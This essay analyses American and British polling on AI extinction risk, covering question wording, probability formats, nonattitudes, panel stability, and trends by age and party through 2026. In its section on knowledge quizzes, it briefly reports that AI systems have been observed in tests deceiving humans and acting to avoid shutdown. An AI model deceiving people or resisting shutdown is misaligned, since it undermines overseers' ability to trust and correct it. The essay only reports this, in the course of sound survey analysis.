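Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that respondents were hiding their real views, perhaps to avoid seeming unhinged. It asked them to guess what share of Americans would call extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18 percent and the median was 13 percent, while 9 percent of respondents gave that answer themselves. People may have been slightly reluctant to admit the belief, or they may have overestimated how common it is.

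Answers about whether AI will do more good than harm changed most. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected more good, 41 percent more harm and 46 percent equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48 percent expected more good, 31 percent more harm and 19 percent an even balance. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities suspected that this phrase made people think of hostile machines. The experiment by Hou and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Rethink Priorities had also offered more options for degrees of good and harm, which may have drawn people away from the middle. It recruited through Prolific, whose users view AI more favourably than other Americans do.

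The same words can mean different things to different people. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, reports an October 2025 survey in which 500 American adults said whether they agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An automated interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also considered effects on society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

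Second Raven promotes this kind of interview as a remedy for misleading polls. It also did not randomly assign people to think about society, so those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up its social effects. But the finding fits the idea that people will give gloomier answers to questions that direct their attention to society, or to humanity as a whole, than to questions about AI products.

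### Percentages and odds

Numerical answers are the least reliable of all, though they look more precise than "somewhat likely". When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in June 2023 for the percentage chance of extinction by AI, the mean answer was 26 percent, the median was 15, and the most common answer was about 1. A newspaper could report any of the three as what Americans think. Only 13 percent gave exactly zero, whereas in the April poll an estimated 66 percent had called extinction by AI "not at all likely". The questions covered different periods, but it also seems that many people who would choose "not at all likely" will enter a number above zero on a percentage scale.

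GovAI had found a similar problem. Its respondents rated the chance that each of fifteen disasters would seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population within ten years. Taken literally, their average answers implied that about eight of the fifteen would happen. GovAI suggested, among other explanations, that people had clustered around the middle option, 40 to 60 percent.

The most dramatic case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. Alongside a forecasting tournament for experts, it surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, explains that his team then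 asked the same people again using a different method.

The team first gave respondents about ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples | Reduction |
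|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government using cost-benefit analysis would treat the first risk as one of the world's most serious problems and could ignore the second.

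Anchoring probably explains part of the drop. People tend to give estimates close to numbers they have just seen, and the examples about lightning deaths and future presidents included some very small ones. When Karger's team repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still shown. Asking for percentages may also anchor people, but upward, because most percentages they see in daily life are between 1 and 99.

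The number format alone may also change people's answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages below 1 percent are awkward because they need decimals. It also warns that people find "1 in X" figures hard to compare and may mistake a larger X for a larger risk. In experiments reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived the same risk as greater when they saw it as "1 in X" than as a percentage. Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering as "1 in X". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* gives this some support. People who judged the chance of an avalanche sometimes gave lower estimates as frequencies than as percentages, without being shown any examples of rare events. But they answered in whole numbers,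 so the study can't show how far an open-ended "1 in X" might lower an estimate.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't separate the two effects. It also questioned the same people twice, and some may have taken the new method as a hint that their earlier answers were too high. A split-ballot experiment with four groups would help. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group of each pair would see examples. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader proposed a similar test, in which some people would see the rare events expressed as tiny percentages and others would see odds for common events only.

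The lower figure may not be more accurate. Avital Morris and the institute wrote in a separate article that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then overestimate them. 80,000 Hours also reports that Karger was unsure whether respondents who picked the lowest number available had no feel for small probabilities or were trying to say that the risk was tiny. He recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15 percent. For many people, 15 percent, 2 percent and 1 in 30 million may all mean "unlikely". A median probability from the general public can therefore show that people think extinction is unlikely, but it is not reliable enough to use in a calculation.

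### The dispute over Blue Rose Research's poll

Some critics accuse pollsters of designing questions to get the answers they want. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) is a set of slides from a polling firm that works on Democratic messaging. One slide reports that 69 percent of Americans would expect AI to be mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, while 17 percent would expect it to be mostly beneficial. The slides are mainly about jobs and living costs, and the last one shows how well a political advertisement about AI increases support for Democrats.

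The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid technological change, called the poll a campaign tool. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* accuses Blue Rose of false choices, emotional language and selective headlines. ITIF is also defending its own view that higher productivity requires technology to eliminate some jobs, and the paper ends by promoting ITIF's programme for displaced workers. Blue Rose does not appear to have published a reply, but its slides contain enough detail to check the main charges.

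The complaint about false choices is fair. Blue Rose asked whether government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, or helping those companies innovate, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Fifty-eight percent chose the workers and 20 percent chose the companies. People who think innovation would help workers had no suitable answer. Gizmodo nevertheless presented the result as a sign that the public rejects the industry's economic promises.

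ITIF's charge that Blue Rose primed its respondents is weaker. ITIF objects that Blue Rose described the economy as "rigged for the elite" and then treated the 64 percent who agreed as confirmation. But Blue Rose also let respondents choose the opposite view, that things in America are mostly fair. It asked that question in December 2025, in a different survey from the AI questions, which it asked in January and March 2026. The slides don't show the order of questions within each survey, so some priming remains possible.

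Blue Rose and ITIF can both be criticized for highlighting results selectively. ITIF says Blue Rose buried its most balanced finding, that 44 percent of Americans were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic about the future development of AI. It also dismisses the question about AI more intelligent than humans as science fiction. That question is limited, because people can expect such an AI to be harmful without expecting anyone to build it, and "harmful" need not mean extinction. But ITIF omits another result from the same slide, that 18 percent were optimistic, 39 percent pessimistic and 29 percent not sure about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole.

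The pessimists' share was almost the same on both questions, while the optimists' share fell by more than half. Polls by Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac in 2026 also found similar negative shares and very different positive ones. Negative answers sometimes vary too, as the share expecting more harm than good differed by ten points between Monmouth and Rethink Priorities. But in all three pairs of polls, the positive answers varied far more than the negative ones, so a headline about how many Americans are hopeful about AI needs even more checking than one about how many are worried.

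## Check what respondents know about AI

Pollsters are most likely to create opinions when they ask about things people know little about. Best and McDermott tested this in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* by asking about the USA Patriot Act, a counter-terrorism law that most Americans knew little about. In several experiments, simple changes to the wording and answer options greatly altered the opinions people reported.

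Most people have at least heard of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 5 percent of American adults had heard nothing at all about it and another 19 percent had heard only a little. But people can hear about AI every day without considering whether it could kill everyone, so some answers about extinction may still be nonattitudes.

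### How researchers detect nonattitudes

One method is to ask about something that doesn't exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law they had made up. About a third gave an opinion for or against, according to *Other problems with polls*. When the researchers offered "no opinion" as an answer, at most 10 percent gave an opinion.

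People may have based these answers on attitudes they already held. A person who distrusts Congress might guess that repealing one of its laws is a good idea. Similarly, someone who has never thought about extinction may tell a pollster they are concerned because of a real distrust of technology companies. The experiment also doesn't mean that a third of the answers in every poll are made up, since people know more about AI than about a fictitious law.

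An explicit "no opinion" or "not sure" option matters because many people will admit to having no view if a question is hard and the pollster lets them. In the Annenberg surveys, 8 percent of respondents were unsure what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years, but 26 percent were unsure about household utility costs and 30 percent about competition with China. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* also found that the public answered "don't know" more often than experts did about AI's future effects on abilities such as creativity and decision-making.

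If a questionnaire has a middle option but no "don't know", people without an opinion may choose the middle. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. One item about AI "hallucinations" stated, wrongly, that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way. About 49 percent disagreed, 15 percent agreed, and 36 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. Since the statement is false, most of the people in the middle probably didn't know the answer.

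That item also tested knowledge, which is another way to judge how much thought is behind an opinion. People did better on some of the other items. Three-quarters knew that AI may be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. They seem to know less about how the technology works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Forty-five percent thought ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

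People who make such mistakes are less likely to have followed the main argument about extinction. That argument concerns systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and a program that reads from a script has no goals. They can still reasonably fear AI, just as people can reasonably worry about nuclear accidents without knowing how a reactor works.

Researchers can also ask people to explain their answers, or compare their answers to related questions and look for contradictions.

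### A consistency check on the Yahoo/YouGov poll

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked Americans how likely five predictions were to come true "at some point in the future", and 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. This poll is a good candidate for a consistency check.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
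| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

The first and fourth rows are hard to reconcile. Only 39 percent of the sample thought it unlikely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. Even if all of them expected AI to escape human control, they would account for only 39 of the 63 percent who expected this. The remaining 24 percent must have called both predictions likely:

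61 + 63 − 100 = 24 percent

This is the minimum. If people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, the share would be about 38 percent (0.61 × 0.63).

One prediction was that AI would escape control because it was so intellectually advanced, and most people who expect that presumably don't also expect AI to stay at or below the human level forever. Both predictions could still come true. A computer virus can spread out of control without being intelligent, and an AI equal to a clever human might be hard to control if it ran in thousands of copies.

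Even if only one of the predictions can come true, a person could reasonably call both likely. Someone who gives each a 45 percent chance might describe both as "somewhat likely". The two answers would contradict each other only if the person thought each prediction more likely than not. Since 22 percent called one prediction very likely and 25 percent the other, there may be nobody who gave that answer to both.

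Some of the overlap probably comes from people who had no view. The poll had no "not sure" option for these predictions, but the question just before, about AI's overall effect on humanity, did, and 13 percent chose it. Suppose the same 13 percent had no opinion about the predictions either and called all of them likely. Without them, 48 percent of the sample called one prediction likely and 50 percent called the other likely. Both groups come from the remaining 87 percent, so at least 11 percent of the sample (48 + 50 − 87) would still have called both likely.

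Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Each of the five predictions won majority agreement, whether hopeful, frightening or reassuring, which is what this habit would produce. The poll didn't include the opposite statements, such as "humans will always be able to control AI", so we can't tell how many people would have agreed with those too.

Many of the 53 percent in the headline figure were therefore probably saying only that AI might destroy humanity. The share who called it very likely, 20 percent, is a better estimate of how many Americans expected it, although some of them may also have been agreeing out of habit.

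### What people have in mind when they answer

"AI" covers many technologies, and poll respondents may picture any of them. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent. Another 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 7 percent mentioned images and videos.

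Pew asked about AI in general, so this result doesn't show that films have little to do with public fear of AI. A question about future AI systems threatening human survival may well bring *The Terminator* to mind for people who would otherwise think of ChatGPT.

Second Raven's automated interviewer asked people what they had pictured when weighing the benefits and drawbacks of AI products. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had thought of AI in abstract or futuristic terms unrelated to anything they used. When people raised harms to society, they most often mentioned job losses, followed closely by privacy and surveillance. Extinction was not among the recurring concerns, although a question about "products and services" doesn't prompt people to think about it.

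A broader question produced similar worries. Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 American adults answering questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). The first question was how they felt, "broadly speaking", about artificial intelligence. The pollsters transcribed and categorised the answers, and the largest group, 33 percent, was "concerned but mixed". The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). A few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control, the closest the reported answers came to the argument about extinction.

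Slingshot gave no figure for how many people mentioned extinction, so it could have been a small minority or almost nobody. The pollsters later raised the subject themselves. They quoted Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. Most did not, but the question measured opinions of Musk more than opinions about extinction.

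These answers fit the British survey in which only 9 percent named AI when asked for likely causes of human extinction. Few people seem to bring up extinction unprompted, yet most say they are concerned when a pollster mentions it. This suggests that most of them have not thought about the subject much. It doesn't prove that their concern is a nonattitude, since people also rarely mention house fires when asked how they feel about their homes.

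### Whether people who know more are more worried

If fear of extinction came mainly from ignorance, the best-informed people should be the least worried. The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute sponsored and announced as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

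*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a set of slides by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, describes a 16-item quiz about what AI can already do. The firm classed 24 percent of respondents as high scorers (12 or more correct answers), 61 percent as moderate (8 to 11) and 15 percent as low (7 or fewer). It later described "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and asked people to rate reasons for and against developing it.

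| Answers about superhuman AI | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Creating abundance is a good reason to develop it | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| It should never be developed, or only once confirmed safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

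The 31-point gap on extinction is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is roughly 7 points with about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers. However, the question didn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is or how much they worry about it. Someone can agree that extinction would be a good reason not to build a machine while doubting that the machine could cause it.

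High scorers may also be readier to give a definite answer, since they rated most of the six benefits of superhuman AI as good reasons more often than low scorers did, too. But their average lead was 8 points on the benefits, compared with 25 points on the six risks, so this readiness explains only part of the gap on the risks.

Another possible cause is confusion about the scale, which ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad". A hurried respondent might have rated extinction "very bad" because extinction is bad, and Bryson Gillette would have counted this as rejecting the reason. People who rush would probably also do badly on a quiz. But low scorers were much less likely to want superhuman AI banned or delayed until it is safe, and that question was less likely to be misread.

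The quiz may create some of the link between knowing about AI and worrying about extinction. It counted people as correct if they knew that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Researchers have observed both in tests, so the scoring is defensible. But these facts are also part of the case for worrying about extinction, so a quiz that includes them will tend to give worried people higher scores. A fairer quiz would also include facts that reassure people, or cover only neutral facts about how AI works.

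Just under half of the respondents knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can resist being shut down. Yet 66 percent considered potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. At least 16 percent of the sample must therefore have held this view without knowing that AI can deceive people, one of the facts that most directly supports it.

Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46 percent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39 percent of low scorers on the quiz. Daily AI users matched the low scorers, at 39 percent. Some of these people may be overconfident, or may work in the industry and stand to gain from it. Bogus respondents could add to the pattern, because someone who answers every question positively would claim to be an expert and a daily AI user, approve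 of unrestricted development and fail the quiz.

### Users and non-users

Many surveys measure how often people use AI, which is easier than testing what they know. The Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, which used a randomly recruited panel, compared people who had not used AI in the past month with light users (up to "a few times") and heavy users ("many times" or almost daily).

| Expected impact over the next 10 years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
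|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for the United States | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Not sure about the United States | 15% | 7% | 5% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for personal privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Non-users were nearly twice as likely as heavy users to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, but the two groups had almost identical expectations about jobs and privacy. In most other areas, heavy users expected more benefits and fewer harms than non-users did. On education, for example, 44 percent of heavy users expected a positive impact and 31 percent a negative one, compared with 14 and 49 percent of non-users. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, so we don't know whether heavy users and non-users differ on that too.

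Using AI also differs from knowing how it works. A person can use a chatbot every day and still believe it looks up its answers in a database. In a May 2026 poll of 1,501 adults, covered in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it.

People who have worked in technology are a better test, and one survey asked them about human extinction. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43 percent of them were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all adults. But 51 percent were not concerned, compared with 45 percent of all adults, so fewer were undecided. Experience in the industry seems to be linked more to whether people have an opinion than to which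 opinion they have, although many technology jobs have little to do with AI.

### Why these comparisons can't show the effect of information

People choose what to learn about and which AI products to use, so the quiz results don't show that teaching people about AI would make them more worried, and the data on users don't show that letting people try it would calm them down.

Suppose that half of a group of 100 people are worried about AI, and that using AI never changes anyone's mind. The worried people tend to avoid it, so only 15 of them use it, compared with 30 of the others. Then 15 of the 45 users are worried (33 percent), compared with 35 of the 55 non-users (64 percent). This gap is larger than Annenberg's, even though using AI had no effect on worry.

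The quiz results have a similar problem. High scorers thought about AI's long-term impact more often than others, so some may have learned about deception and shutdown because they were already worried. They were also older, richer and more likely to have a degree. Any of these differences could affect both how much people know and how cautious they are.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) did this in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, using a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, such as conscious robots and the use of realistic photos and audio clips to mislead voters. Extinction was not one of the eight. After adjustment for gender, education, income, party, religiosity and attitudes to science and innovation, people who had used a tool like ChatGPT scored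 0.26 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who hadn't. This difference is small, about the same as the one between men and women. The adjustment left out age and unmeasured characteristics such as general anxiety. It also could not show whether using AI had reduced people's concern or less concerned people had been more willing to try it.

To find out how information affects people's answers, researchers have to choose at random who receives it. Some experiments do this by showing one group arguments about AI risk and comparing its answers with those of a control group.

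## Check whether the concern lasts

A steady national figure doesn't show that the same people stay worried. If two polls both find 45 percent concerned, a fifth of the population may have stopped worrying between them while another fifth started. Interviewing the same people twice would reveal this, though some may give a different answer the second time without having changed their minds.

### People who change their answers

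Philip Converse's division of the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random leads to a simple formula. Let *s* be the share with fixed opinions. On a question with two possible answers, everyone else has an even chance of giving a different answer the second time. The share of the whole sample that switches is therefore:

(1 − *s*)/2

If 20 percent of respondents switch answers, *s*, the share with fixed opinions, is 60 percent. The other 40 percent answer at random, and half of them give the same answer twice by chance. So 80 percent repeat their answer, but only 60 percent have a fixed opinion. On the typical question in Converse's own survey, about 35 percent switched, which implies that only 30 percent had fixed opinions.

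The same model gives an estimate of lasting concern. In any one poll, half of the random answerers will say they are concerned. Half of them also switch answers, so the share of respondents who switch equals the share who report concern at random. Subtracting that share from a poll's headline figure leaves the people who would report concern every time. The table shows the result for Quinnipiac's 73 percent and for a YouGov figure of 45 percent from April 2026.

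| Share who switch | Share with fixed opinions | Always concerned, if the poll finds 73% | Always concerned, if the poll finds 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| 20% | 60% | 53% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 48% | 20% |

These estimates assume that random answers split evenly. Many people without an opinion may lean towards "concerned", because it seems the safer answer to a question about human survival. If they choose it seven times out of ten, they switch only 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An overall switching rate of 20 percent would then mean that 52 percent of people have fixed opinions, and that the always-concerned part of Quinnipiac's 73 percent is 40 points rather than 53.

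Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that imprecise questions also produce switching. Suppose a woman's worry about AI stays at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she has to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not very concerned" without being told where the line between them falls. She may place it at 4 one month and at 6 the next, so her answer changes although her attitude hasn't. When Achen allowed for this kind of error in Converse's data, the underlying attitudes looked very stable. He also found nearly as much error in the answers of educated and politically interested people as in everyone else's, which suggested that the questions were at fault. Critics replied that his method treats all short-term wavering as error, even when it reflects real ambivalence.

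One way to test these explanations is to look at how far people's answers move. Someone close to the line between two neighbouring answers will move between them, while someone answering at random will often jump from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned".

### A survey that interviewed the same people twice

Researchers do not appear to have published a study in which they asked the same people about AI extinction twice. The closest evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,241 American adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. It asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how positive or negative AI's impact on the United States would be over the next ten years.

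The national share expecting a negative impact hardly changed, from 42 percent in the first full sample to 39 percent in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. Individual answers were less stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between people's first and second answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the first answer perfectly predicts the second.

This correlation fits Converse's and Achen's accounts equally well. On Converse's model, some people repeat their answers exactly and the rest answer at random. If both groups have the same spread of answers, the correlation equals the share of people who repeat theirs, so about 64 percent had fixed opinions and 36 percent were guessing. On Achen's model, everyone may have had a lasting attitude, which the question measured with a good deal of error.

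Among Annenberg's other questions, the correlation between answers given four months apart was 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it. People's opinions about AI's impact were therefore about as consistent as their reports of their own behaviour, although their use of AI may really have changed in that time. By this standard, most of the opinions don't seem random.

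The correlation probably overstates how stable the whole public's views are, because it covers only 1,089 people and leaves out about one in eight of those interviewed twice, mostly people who were unsure at least once. Extinction is also a stranger subject than AI's impact on the country, so answers about it may vary more. If answers on the two subjects varied equally, about 18 percent of people would switch on a two-way question, and about 55 percent of Americans would tell Quinnipiac they were concerned every time it asked. The 55 percent estimate is more likely to be too high than too low under Converse's assumptions.

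A third interview with the same people would help separate noise from real changes in opinion, as it did in Converse's data. Pew Research Center and YouGov could do this because both survey standing panels.

### National totals since 2021

Even totals are hard to track over time, because pollsters seldom repeat a question about AI word for word. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on the subject are rare and most surveys are snapshots. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race.

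| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Concern fell by ten points after April 2023 and had recovered nine of them by April 2026, so comparing only those two months would suggest almost no change. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June 2025 poll, so the margin on a change between two polls of that size is about 5.7 points. The fall from 43 to 36 percent exceeds that margin, and the rise from 37 to 43 barely does. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that opinion on most repeated policy questions never moved by as much as six points. By their standard, concern about AI extinction is less stable than opinion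 on a typical policy question, but it has stayed within a fairly narrow range.

The dip in concern about extinction in late 2024 was probably real, since the March 2025 poll found almost the same level, but it may be partly an accident of the sample. MarketingProfs reports that 72 percent of respondents to the same December survey were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI, so at most 28 percent were. When YouGov put a similar question to workers in July 2023, March 2024, August 2024 and June 2025, 34 or 35 percent were concerned each time. The December respondents may have been unusually relaxed, or the figures may describe different groups.

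The share of Americans who were very concerned about AI ending the human race was 19 percent at the start of the series in April 2023 and 18 percent at its end in April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Despite three years of news about AI, the share who were not sure rose from 13 percent to 18 percent. The two polls placed the question in very different questionnaires, which could account for that rise.

General worry about AI was higher in 2024 and early 2025 than in 2023, while concern about extinction was lower. Rethink Priorities runs Pulse, a large recurring survey that asks American adults how much they worry about AI's effects on their lives and on society. In April 2023, before Pulse began, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent worried only a little or not at all. The figure was 56 percent in the second Pulse wave, from February to April 2025, but most of the drop had happened by the first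 wave, in July to September 2024. Between the two waves, the share who worried "a fair amount" rose only from 27 to 29 percent. People may have become more aware of everyday harms such as deepfakes and job losses while the extinction debate received less attention.

Rethink Priorities summarises the trend with the "probability of superiority", the chance that a randomly chosen person from one survey is more worried than a randomly chosen person from another, with ties split evenly. A result of 50 percent means no overall difference. The result was 59 percent for early 2025 compared with April 2023, and 57 percent compared with June 2023. Because the surveys questioned different people, they can't show how many individuals became more worried. Rethink Priorities nevertheless interprets the results to mean that 57 to 59 percent of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have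 in 2023.

The longest series, from Pew Research Center, measures whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026) report all six readings in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023, when ChatGPT and similar tools came into wide use. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The public seems to have reacted to one large change and then settled, much as Page and Shapiro's account of collective opinion would predict.

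People's reasons for concern can change while their overall level of concern stays the same. In the same Pew surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a steeper rise on a similar question, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Steady answers to a general question about concern are therefore weak evidence that fear of extinction has been steady.

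There is less data from Britain. The news was full of warnings about human survival during the week of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted for governments and companies in November 2023. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18 percent of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50 percent thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures were essentially the same as in an earlier poll, so the summit coverage seems to have made little difference to what people thought of first.

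### Movement beneath a steady total

Pew's total was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, but the age groups behind it moved in different directions.

| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Change, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | −2 |
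| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% | 0 |

Young adults became much more worried while people in their fifties and early sixties became less so, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. We also can't infer young adults' fear of extinction from their general worry about AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. On Pew's question about general worry that year, older people were more worried than young adults by 19 points.

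Liberals have also become more concerned than conservatives. In 2023, according to YouGov, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was 44 percent among conservatives.

The change among liberals is too large to be chance. If each poll had included only 250 liberals, the margin of error on the change would have been about 9 points, or perhaps 11 after allowing for weighting. The one-point fall among conservatives is not statistically significant.

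A reader of the national total could easily have missed this. Suppose that liberals are a quarter of American adults and conservatives slightly more than a third, and that everyone else's views stayed the same. The total would have risen by:

(0.25 × 19) − (0.35 × 1) = 4.4 points

This equals the margin of error for a change between two simple random samples of 1,000 people. It would raise the national figure from the 43 to 46 percent that YouGov found in 2023 to about 47 to 50 percent in September 2026. The true figure could differ if moderates also changed their minds.

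### Whether Americans are sorting by party

Partisan sorting happens when people adopt the view associated with their political side, so that an issue that used to cut across the parties begins to divide them. If concern about AI extinction risk comes to depend on party loyalty, it may change when the parties' leaders do.

John Zaller's theory implies that it could happen, since attentive people resist messages that clash with their political leanings. A test by the messaging firm Engagious offers some sign of this. The firm told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had issued warnings. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Politicians have begun to send signals too. Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent figure on the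 American left, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Two YouGov polls show different gaps between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll on 18–21 September 2026. That is a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. Six months earlier, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, the gap was only 9 points, at 46 and 37 percent. The parties may have moved apart between the polls. But "very serious" is also a stronger answer than "somewhat concerned", and the parties may differ more in how strongly they feel than in whether they worry at all.

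Annenberg's surveys are evidence against partisan sorting, at least before September. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share expecting AI to harm the country fell from 45 to 41 percent among Democrats and from 38 to 36 percent among Republicans, so the gap narrowed slightly. On a local, practical issue, events moved both parties in the same direction, with opposition to new data centres near people's homes rising sharply from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans.

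The YouGov figures on extinction therefore fit an early, one-sided form of sorting. Liberals have become much more worried, but conservatives have not become less worried, and more than four in ten of them are still concerned. Age may account for some of the shift, because young adults tend to be more liberal than older ones and their general worry about AI has grown quickly. Some people may also have started calling themselves liberal since 2023. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether liberals had become more worried about AI or people who were already worried had become liberal.

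### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, the extinction debate reached a far larger audience than before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

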